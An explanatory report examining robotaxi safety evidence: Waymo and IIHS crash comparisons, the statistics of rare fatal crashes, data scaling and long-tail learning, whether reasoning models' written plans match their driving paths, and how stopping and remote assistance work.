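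On its website, Waymo applies the same method to newer data, which covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, the company gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

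Over the same distance, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,024 crashes in which somebody was hurt. Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. The main types were:

| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
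| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Three is a small number, but the 95% interval for the reduction still runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. They excluded the 78% of the 736 crashes that did not meet this test, then compared the remaining crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

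Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3% higher than the human rate. For crashes involving cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69.

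The study is a preprint that involved many subjective decisions, and its mileage data still came from Waymo. It also can't test the 2024 finding about dawn and dusk, since it counts both as daylight. But its results don't depend on Waymo's choice of benchmark. That choice matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the wider urban area is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the busy streets where its cars drive.

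Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo counts minor injuries that the police might never hear about. The size of the advantage in that city is therefore quite uncertain.

In serious rear-end crashes, Jang found about one case in which the automated vehicle hit the car in front for every eight in which it was hit from behind. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. Braking for no reason could make the automated vehicles' ratio look better, because they would be hit more often without being counted as at fault. However, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones. That difference could be due to chance, since the uncertainty interval runs from 65% less to 3% more, but there is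 no sign that Waymo's cars were hit more often.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anybody involved, including people outside its car, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The second point is convincing, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not it has passengers.

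None of these comparisons uses a careful driver as the benchmark. The human average includes people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", as IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To match Waymo's 68% reduction, alert, sober drivers would need a crash involvement rate 68% below the human average. Nobody can check directly whether they do, because there is no record of how many miles people drive while alert and sober.

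According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re found that its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars built from 2018 to 2021. Newer safety equipment on Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference. However, the comparison doesn't separate attentive, sober drivers from distracted or impaired ones.

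### Why deaths take so many miles

These figures say little about deaths, which are too rare. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of having none in m miles:

P(no fatal crash) = exp(−m / 45 million)

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. At the human rate, about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and the chance of having none would be exp(−1.1), or 33%. The result is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

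For a clean record to be convincing at the usual 95% level, the chance of getting it at the human rate has to fall below 5%. That takes three times the average distance between fatal crashes, since exp(−3) is about 0.05, or roughly 136 million miles. Every fatal crash raises the requirement, even if another driver caused it:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
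|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |

If Waymo's true rate were half that of human drivers, Waymo would need to drive over 800 million miles to have about an 80% chance of proving it.

The human rate on Waymo's streets may also be lower than one per 45 million miles. Slower roads tend to have fewer deaths per mile, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. At the national rate from Goodall's data, one fatal involvement per 65 million miles, a clean record would have to last 195 million miles. Waymo says that its 271 million miles are not yet enough to detect a difference in deaths.

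Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that it would prevent many deaths that people cause. But the simulations cover only situations in which humans crashed, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause where people drive without trouble.

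### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation. An obvious defence in such a case is that an attentive human would have hit the child too, perhaps harder. Waymo's standard for making that argument is NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which describes a sober driver who is already looking at the danger.

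Whether the defence works depends heavily on how fast the imagined driver is going. Suppose a child runs out 8 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 mph on a dry road. These figures are invented and don't describe the Santa Monica crash. The stopping formula used earlier gives:

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Time before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 20 mph | 0.3 seconds | Hits the child at about 4 mph |
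| Attentive human | 20 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at 20 mph |
| Attentive human who slowed for the school | 12 mph | 1 second | Stops in time |

The computer does far better than a person when both start at the same speed. But a person who knows that children run out near schools might have been driving slower than 20 mph. Comparing them at the same speed measures reactions but leaves out the decision to slow down beforehand, where human judgement would help most.

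Assuming that every attentive driver slows to 12 mph would be equally unfair, since many people drive past schools at or above the limit. A better test would measure how fast drivers passed that school at that time of day, then calculate how many could have stopped. If most couldn't have, the automated car's quick reactions would be a benefit to the child. That still wouldn't excuse the car for not slowing down, because at 12 mph its faster reactions would have let it stop in under 4 metres.

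### Fewer crashes, but different ones

Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the challenging situations that people meet. That is a good argument for common dangers, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. It is much weaker for rare scenes, as a made-up example shows:

| Crashes per billion miles | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
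|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Unusual scenes | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 4,020 | 1,300 |

This fleet has about 68% fewer crashes overall, the same reduction as in the IIHS study, although it is five times as dangerous in unusual scenes. Over 50 million miles, it would have 65 crashes, including five in unusual scenes, compared with one in unusual scenes for human drivers. The five might be recorded as different types, such as rear-end, angle and pedestrian, so an analyst looking only at crash types would probably not notice anything odd.

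One response is that the total harm matters, so an injury avoided at an intersection counts as much as one caused in a construction zone. Replacing the human drivers in this example would prevent 2,720 crashes per billion miles. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that supports early deployment on similar grounds, finding that introducing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is strong if the choice is between this fleet and the average driver.

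But the extra crashes may put road workers, police officers and children getting off school buses in more danger even if most road users face less, and these people have no say in whether a robotaxi comes past. The errors also come in clusters, as when several Waymos entered the same closed lane. A single car that steers into a crowded shelter could kill a dozen people. A severe crash can also end a programme, whatever its average safety record. Teoh and colleagues point out that one crash each was enough to shut down the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise.

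Regulators can use crashes per mile to judge whether a fleet reduces harm overall, and use how often it fails when it encounters a closed lane or school bus to decide where it may drive.

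## Do more data and reasoning models cure the problem?

Developers mainly use two remedies for cars that drive well in ordinary traffic but badly in rare scenes, more training data and models that reason about the scene in words. More data improves average driving fairly predictably, but it improves driving in rare scenes much more slowly. The best reasoning models handle rare scenes better than older systems do, though their written reasoning seems to contribute little to the improvement.

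### The case for scale

End-to-end training needs far less labelling than training a separate perception system. Engineers record camera footage and the path a human driver then took, and train the network to produce the same path. Nobody has to draw a box around each pedestrian, so every hour of driving can become training data.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied how much the extra hours help. The team, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, trained a simple network on datasets that doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192, recorded in more than ten countries. The network takes in three camera images, the car's motion and a navigation command, and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The error of such networks usually follows a power law:

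error ∝ (hours of data)^c

The exponent c is negative. If it were −0.2 (an illustrative value), each doubling of the data would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. A dataset of 8,192 hours would have to grow to about 262,000 hours, an amount the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall could record by driving 58 hours each. Naumann and colleagues also found that with plenty of data, a larger network improved faster than a smaller one at lane keeping, lane changes and turns.

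Low error on recorded drives doesn't guarantee good driving. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path but the recording continues regardless, so a small mistake never leads to a bigger one. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator and has to recover from its own mistakes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a 2025 scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found stronger agreement between the two kinds of test. That is encouraging, because open-loop tests take far fewer resources.

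Large fleets also encounter more rare events. *UniUGP* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, reports that Waymo has published 4,021 recorded segments of events that occur in less than 0.003% of daily driving. If that is a share of driving time, it is about a tenth of a second per hour, so a company with 20 cars would take years to collect as many.

Engineers can simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. GAIA-2, a model from the British company Wayve, generates driving scenes from several camera angles and lets engineers control what is in them (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*). For example, an engineer could request a hundred scenes of crowded bus shelters in low sun.

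However, the generated shelters might not look enough like real ones. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) notes that sensor data from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, differ a lot from real data. More realistic rendering takes a lot of computing and often produces visual errors. At the shelter, the failure depends on how the glass reflects the street. If a video generator draws the people behind the glass too clearly, the car learns to handle an easier scene than the real one.

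More hours of recorded driving also can't ensure that an end-to-end network learns to distinguish a full shelter from an empty one. A human driver takes the same path past both, and the network is trained to reproduce that path, so it can match the driver perfectly without learning the difference. The difference would matter only if the car had to swerve, which almost never happens in the recordings.

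### Rare classes stay rare

Adding ordinary driving to a dataset mostly adds more of what it already contains. In the Nvidia data, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turns and 3% was lane changes. Only 5% was on snow or ice. The researchers kept the mix the same at every dataset size, so their scaling results describe average driving and can't show how quickly a network learns about a rare hazard such as a fallen ladder.

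*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how rarely some things appear in driving datasets. The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, combined 11 well-known datasets, for a total of 423,798 images. Over eight months, annotators searched every image by hand for 90 rare classes, such as firefighters, wheelchairs and temporarily invalid road markings. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one in 1,380, and some appear in fewer than 50.

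Doubling such a dataset might turn 50 images of a class into 100, but the class would still make up the same small share of the training data. Engineers get more from the same effort by selecting rare scenes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

Finding those scenes is difficult. The SearchAD annotators spent more than a minute on each image. At that pace, labeling an hour of video from one camera at ten frames a second would take at least 600 hours. Embacher and colleagues therefore tested whether software models could find the scenes by ranking images by how well they matched a description such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches".

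The best model that had not trained on the dataset reached a mean average precision of 14.27%. This score averages the share of correct images in the ranked results, measured at each correct image. If a class had two images and the model ranked them 5th and 20th, the score for that class would be (1/5 + 2/20) / 2, or 15%. The model sometimes returned images of ambulances when asked for medical staff, and of dirty windscreens when asked for fog. Training a weaker model on the labelled images raised its score from 9.14% to 12.06%, which is still low.

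A robotaxi company can also search for hard braking, complaints or requests for remote help. But it would find only the scenes that changed how a car drove or that somebody noticed, so it would miss the shelter.

### Mobileye's argument about the tail

A network may learn slowly from rare scenes even when they are in the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give a mathematical reason in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Both work at Mobileye, and Shalev-Shwartz helped design the RSS rules.

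The argument starts with ordinary scenes that have more than one right answer. A driver behind a slow lorry can reasonably overtake or wait, but the recording contains only one of these choices. Even if a network already rates the two as equally good, one example pushes it towards "overtake" and another towards "wait". These pushes cancel out on average but leave random noise in the network's weights, which can drown out what it learned from a rare scene.

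In their model, 90% of examples are ordinary and have two equally correct labels. The rest are rare and have one correct label each. If a rare scene has probability p, then after T training examples it has pushed the weights in the right direction about p · T times. The noise grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is:

p · T / √(T/d) = p · √(T · d)

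The network learns the rare scene once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes roughly 1/(d · p²) examples. Suppose d is 10,000 and one example in a million shows the scene. The network then needs 100 million examples, in which the scene appears 100 times. If the scene is ten times rarer, the network needs 10 billion examples, in which it appears 1,000 times. So a rarer scene takes longer to turn up, and the network also needs more examples of it.

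Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then consider a whole tail of rare scenes, in which the r-th most common has a probability proportional to r^−β. A smaller β means a heavier tail. Halving the share of scenes the network hasn't learned takes 16 times as much data when β is 2, and 1,024 times as much when β is 1.25.

The mathematics is useful, but its assumptions are pessimistic. Each rare scene has its own arbitrary label, so learning one never helps with another, although on a real road it might. The model is also a very small network, and the article contains no measurements from driving. The article suggests, without proof, that deep networks would do even worse.

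By the same formula, if engineers can make a rare scene ten times as common in training, the network needs only a hundredth as many examples, but to do that they again have to find such scenes.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells driving systems and competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning. The article ends by directing readers to Mobileye's own approach to the problem. But it claims only that collecting more data without choosing it carefully brings diminishing returns, not that end-to-end learning can't work. That claim fits the SearchAD figures well.

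### How a vision-language-action model reads a scene

A vision-language-action model might need fewer examples of each rare scene, because it starts with general knowledge from text and images unrelated to driving. *UniUGP* describes how such a model turns an image into a path.

An image encoder converts each camera frame into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small patch of the picture. The driving instruction becomes tokens too. A language model then writes out its reasoning one piece of text at a time, calculating probabilities for each piece from the images, the instruction and what it has written so far.

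Another part of the model produces the path. During training, engineers mix a real driver's path with random noise:

noisy path = τ · path + (1 − τ) · noise

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the driver's path). The network learns which way to shift the noisy points to recover that path. On the road, it starts from noise and shifts the points in small steps until they form a path that suits the scene. *UniUGP* can also generate a video of what should happen next, but engineers can switch this off in the car to save computation.

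A reasoning model's general knowledge could make up for what the detector misses at the bus shelter. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A system that reasons can infer that a child may follow, and can slow down before one appears. At the shelter, a model might use the same clues as a human driver to infer that people may be inside, and write that the car should stay out.

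### Training on reasons

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 20,000 unusual driving clips with written reasons, built to teach this kind of inference. The researchers work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Motional, a robotaxi developer. According to Motional's announcement, *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026), the clips total 105 hours and come from 10,000 hours of human driving.

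Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of each candidate clip from 1 to 10. Human experts checked every clip that scored 5 or more and confirmed about 82% of them. Gemini models also drafted the annotations, which people then corrected. Some annotations describe where things are, and others explain the driver's decision. Gemini had access to what the driver did next when it wrote these explanations, so they fit the action but may not be the driver's real reasons.

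The most relevant annotations for the shelter case are the counterfactual ones, which label other things the driver could have done as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. They can mark steering into the shelter as unsafe, which a recording of someone driving past doesn't show. These labels were also the hardest to get right. Before correction, the human experts agreed with 76% of them, compared with 85% of the explanations of decisions.

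Huang and colleagues report that adding the reasons to the training improved planning, even when the model no longer wrote any reasoning while driving. This suggests that learning to explain a scene also changes how the network represents it.

But the dataset would probably not include the shelter, because a clip qualified only if the unusual thing made the car brake, change lanes or otherwise drive differently.

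### Consistent with its own mistakes

Yang and colleagues designed a planner that writes its reasoning only when a scene looks complex. A small network called the Arbiter rates the scene's complexity from the camera image. If the scene looks simple, the model immediately chooses a steering action and a speed action, such as "straight" and "keep speed". If it looks complex, the model first fills in a fixed form covering the conditions, critical objects, free lanes and plan.

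A rule-based checker then compares the form with the chosen action. For example, if the form lists a pedestrian in the car's path, the car must slow down or stop. If it marks a critical object or the visibility as uncertain, the car must not accelerate. Rewarding the model for passing these checks during training raised its pass rate in complex scenes from 62.15% to 97.20%. The share of all scenes in which it chose both actions correctly rose from 70.73% to 80.14%.

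These results come from 574 test scenes in NAVSIM, the same collection of driving recordings that supplied the training data. The researchers then tried six sets of difficult scenes from elsewhere, with about 100 in each:

| Test set | Both actions correct | Passed the consistency check | Complex scenes that the Arbiter rated simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 80.1% | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| Night driving | 71.3% | 88.5% | 19.8% |
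| Complex intersections | 69.4% | 87.5% | 20.5% |
| Dense urban traffic | 68.7% | 86.2% | 21.2% |
| Construction zones | 66.8% | 89.1% | 16.7% |
| Low visibility in rain or snow | 59.7% | 80.9% | 33.8% |
| Traffic signs | 56.9% | 78.8% | 38.6% |

The consistency score averaged 85.18% over the six outside sets, and planning accuracy averaged 65.47%. With about 100 scenes in a set, each set's accuracy could be off by nine or ten points by chance, and some of the drop may reflect harder scenes. Still, every outside set scored lower than NAVSIM on every measure.

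The consistency score also doesn't measure whether the form is correct. If the model lists no people at the shelter and keeps going, its action is still consistent with its reasoning. One of the rules penalises slowing down when the form lists no critical object and the lane is free, because that would be phantom braking. Even if the model marked the visibility as uncertain, the rule for uncertainty would only stop the car from accelerating.

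The Arbiter might never trigger reasoning about the shelter anyway. Its training labels classify unobstructed cruising with no threat nearby as simple, and driving past a shelter that appears empty fits that description. The planner would then have to detect that it was missing something before it could reason about what that was.

### Does the path follow the words?

Yang and colleagues' planner chooses from a short list of actions, which makes consistency fairly easy to train and check. Models that produce a full path do much worse. Wagner and colleagues tested ten models on 400 of the 1,000 scenarios in their dataset, KITScenes LongTail. The dataset contains nine-second scenarios from Germany along with experts' written reasoning. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

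The researchers scored each path from 0 to 10. A crash scores 0, a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction scores up to 4, and a path like an expert's scores up to 10. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 had the highest average, 5.06, and its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, scored 4.69. Three driving models without written reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better, but AutoVLA, which also reasons, scored only 3.13. The test was open-loop, so the models' paths had no effect on what happened next.

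The researchers then extracted up to four actions from each written plan, one for steering and one for speed in each of two time periods, and checked whether the model's path contained them. Depending on the model, the path lacked at least one of these actions in 50% to 97% of scenarios. Alpamayo 2's path contained all of them in only 14%.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because a scenario fails if any one of its four actions doesn't match the model's plan. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's actions matched. If matches were independent, all four actions would match in about 10% of scenarios. But a passenger who used the plan to predict the car's actions would still be wrong about nearly half of them.

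When a model's written actions and its path disagreed, the written actions were usually better. For eight of the ten models, the average score rose when a simple program carried out those actions instead of following the model's path. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, the best planners in the test, whose paths were better.

To test whether the reasoning affected the path, the researchers hid it from the part of the model that produces the path. Alpamayo 2's score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. They also made both Alpamayo models write nonsense, and the paths stayed mostly sensible. So the text Alpamayo 2 writes while driving doesn't explain why it was the best planner in the test. At the shelter, such a model could write "people may be waiting behind the glass" and still plan a path through them.

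### Looking at the image or relying on habit

A language model can also write a convincing description of a scene without using the image much. "Pedestrians are waiting at the bus stop" is a likely sentence whenever a bus stop comes up, whether or not anyone is there.

The tests on the Alpamayo models suggest that this problem affects the path less than the text. The path stayed sensible when the text was nonsense, so Wagner and colleagues think the path probably depends directly on the visual information. This doesn't show that the text describes the image correctly.

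Some evidence suggests that models take shortcuts. Two of the smaller models, Molmo2-ER and Cosmos-Reason2, often copied the car's past path from their input and returned it as its future path, which requires no image. Naumann and colleagues left past motion out of their network's input because it can predict future motion so well that a network may learn little else. Yang and colleagues show a simple scene in which full reasoning led the model to describe a risk that wasn't there and drive too cautiously.

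A more direct test would be to show a model matched pairs of images, such as the same shelter full and empty, and check whether its answer changes. A model that wrote "people may be waiting" both times would be relying on a learned association instead of the image. That might be good enough at a shelter, because the car rarely needs to drive there and can avoid it either way. It wouldn't work at a school bus, where the car has to determine whether the stop arm is out now.

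### The cost in reaction time

Reasoning takes time. Yu and colleagues describe the conflict between slow language models and vehicle control, which works in milliseconds, as fundamental and unresolved.

Yang and colleagues measured their model's delay on a data-centre processor at 402 milliseconds per scene without written reasoning and 520 with it. At 30 mph, a car travels 5.4 metres in 402 milliseconds and 7 metres in 520. The written reasoning therefore adds only 1.6 metres, and most of the delay comes from running a model of this size. Both times are well under the one second assumed earlier for a human driver, but they don't include delays from the sensors or brakes.

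Reasoning only in complex scenes cut the average time to 430 milliseconds. It was also more accurate than reasoning in every scene (80.14% compared with 77.87%), perhaps because long reasoning about a simple scene gives the model more chances to invent a hazard. Making the Arbiter more cautious roughly halved the share of complex scenes it missed, from 6.65% to 3.42%, but raised the average time to 471 milliseconds.

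Developers could also train a model on written reasons and then have it drive without writing them. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would keep the benefit of that training. Crash investigators would have no written explanation to consult, but the explanations from models like Alpamayo 2 often don't describe what the car did.

### Why retraining may not remove a fault

Koopman warns that training a car on more examples of a situation it handled badly may not correct the mistake, and cites a failed attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses in Austin. His explanation, which he labels as speculation, is that end-to-end learning makes it easier to get sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but that once the network has learned something bad, it can be very hard to work out which training data would change it.

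The violations in Austin are weak evidence for this, because wrong priorities and a remote assistant's mistake could explain them even if nothing is wrong with how the network learns.

The conjecture is plausible for other reasons. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could find the part of the program that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions and change it. An end-to-end network has no such part, because the same weights affect how it handles school buses, parked coaches and delivery vans. Correcting how it handles one can change how it handles the others.

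New examples are also a tiny share of the training data. A thousand 20-second clips would add less than 0.1% to the largest Nvidia dataset. Engineers can give the new examples more weight in training, but too much weight may make the car stop for every parked bus.

Yang and colleagues' results include a small example of such a side effect. When they added a reward for caution in risky scenes, planning accuracy rose from 79.27% to 80.14%, but the model's score for identifying what was in the scene fell from 90.34% to 88.46%. Giving the reward more weight slightly reduced planning accuracy.

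Engineers also need a lot of evidence to show that they have fixed a fault. To be 95% confident that a retrained car fails at fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, they would need about 3,000 separate encounters without a failure. They would have to start the count again each time they retrained the car.

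## What should a car do when it cannot make sense of a scene?

No matter how well engineers train it, a robotaxi will encounter scenes that its software can't interpret. It can then slow down, stop, pull over or ask a human for help, and its operator can keep it away from places where such scenes are likely. Slowing down is usually the best first step because it has little downside and leaves the other options open. But the car won't take any of these steps on its own unless its software detects that it can't interpret the scene, and current methods of measuring uncertainty don't do this reliably.

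### Slowing from 30 to 20 mph

Human drivers often slow down when something feels wrong, and the stopping formula used earlier shows what a car would gain by doing so near the bus shelter. With a one-second reaction and a dry road (f = 0.75), the stopping distances are:

30 mph: 48.3 / 3.6 + 48.3² / (250 × 0.75) = 13.4 + 12.4 ≈ 26 metres

20 mph: 32.2 / 3.6 + 32.2² / (250 × 0.75) = 8.9 + 5.5 ≈ 14 metres

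Slowing by a third, from 30 mph to 20 mph, cuts the stopping distance by 44%, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. If someone stepped out from the shelter 14.5 metres ahead, a car doing 20 mph would just stop in time. At 30 mph, it would cover 13.4 of those metres before it began to brake, and would hit the person at about 29 mph.

The slower car also gets a longer and better look at the shelter while it can still stop. Suppose it has already reached the lower speed when it is 30 metres from the glass:

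| | 30 mph | 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance, dry road | 26 metres | 14 metres |
| Stopping distance, wet road | 51 metres | 26 metres |
| Time left before it is too late to stop (dry) | 0.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Sensor frames in that time | 3 | 17 |
| Light the glass passes at the last stopping point | 32% | 52% |

The last row uses the same reflection equations and implies that the pane would weaken the lidar echo from the people by about 73% instead of 90%.

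More frames don't always help, though. If the occupancy grid counts each reflected pulse as new evidence, as in the earlier example, the extra frames a slower car collects could increase its confidence in the same mistake.

Slowing from 30 to 20 mph adds only about two seconds to the trip for every 60 metres driven at the lower speed. At a gentle 2 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to slow down, so it would have to begin about 55 metres before the shelter. But slowing is useful only if the car uses the extra time, and the Waymo that slowed for flood water in April 2026 then drove into it.

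### Stopping, and where to stop

If the doubt remains, the car can stop. When a car cannot continue safely, it should reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 car has to reach this state without a human taking over.

The term sounds stricter than it is. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the SAE document defining the automation levels should set a minimum standard for it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3.

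A stopped car can become the main hazard in the scene. Suppose a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and nobody can get past. Ten vehicles join the queue every minute, and at 7.5 metres each, they lengthen it by 75 metres. Within two minutes the queue could reach back through the previous junction and block the cross street, trapping ambulances on either road. Drivers who try to go around the stopped car may have to enter the oncoming lane.

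The doubt that makes a car stop can be trivial. In an article republished by Stockholm University, Barry Brown describes cars that stopped because a traffic cone was slightly out of place, or because another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop. People resolve these situations with a gesture, a glance or the horn.

Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move through a scene it has just failed to interpret and use the same perception system to find a free space at the side of the road. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet because it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. But if the car is unsure about something further ahead and the kerb is clear, pulling over is usually better than blocking the lane.

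### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistants advise their vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless lorries might request help. Waymo's cars request help more freely. According to Waymo's reply, the software contacts a helper in ambiguous situations where more context might be useful, even if it could confidently proceed alone.

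Waymo's system assigns each car's request to a free helper with the right certification, rather than having helpers watch particular cars. The helper can check the car's cameras and sensors and may receive a multiple-choice question, as ABC15 explains. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. For others, the helper suggests a path around an obstacle. The car's software compares the path with what its sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

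A Waymo car that cannot make sense of a scene can ask a person for help, which Waymo (2024) compared to phoning a friend. The car stays in control while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of these requests itself before anyone answers.

Other companies give their helpers a different view and different powers. Zoox's helpers see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, along with the actions it intends to take. Motional's see only the outside of the car. Tesla's can drive the car themselves as a last resort. The table combines the companies' replies with delay figures from the report on Markey's inquiry:

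| Company | The most a helper can do | Where helpers work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suggest a path; move a stopped car onto a fast road's shoulder at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Nevada | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
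| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |

Waymo said in February that it had never used the 2 mph function outside training.

Signal delay matters less than the time a remote helper needs to think. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during the extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the Philippines. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds. A car 30 metres from the shelter at 30 mph reaches it in 2.2 seconds. Remote help is therefore useful mainly once the car has slowed to a crawl or stopped, which is when Motional's helpers usually become involved.

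Delay matters much more when a remote helper drives the car than when the helper only gives advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for advice. Tesla's low speed limit for remote driving reduces that danger, but Tesla is one of the two companies that gave no delay figures.

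### What has to go right

Koopman argues that remote help is safe only if the car recognises that it needs help and the helper understands the scene, has enough time and authority to resolve it, and is right.

A car that is confidently wrong, as at the shelter, has no reason to contact anyone, and adding helpers would make no difference.

A helper who receives a request joins partway through events, and the live view may not show what matters. Koopman's examples include a pedestrian on the ground who may have tripped or been struck, a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, and something caught under the car's tyres. The helper may have to replay what happened before the request while traffic keeps moving around the car.

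A remote helper who understands the scene may still be unable to move the car, because the company may not allow it, for good safety reasons. The car then waits for someone to come and collect it.

The companies mainly say that the car would reject wrong advice. That works for a suggested path, because the software can check it for obstacles. It works much less well when the helper has to interpret something in the scene. The Waymo in Austin that sent a question about a school bus had little basis for rejecting the helper's wrong answer, because its software hadn't been able to answer the question itself.

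A second opinion would be an easy precaution in such a case because the car had already stopped, but a poor camera angle could mislead both helpers.

### Who the helpers are

Markey's office published its findings on 31 March 2026. All seven companies had refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Only Waymo had helpers overseas. They make up about half of its helpers, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. Delays varied widely. No federal standard covers this work.

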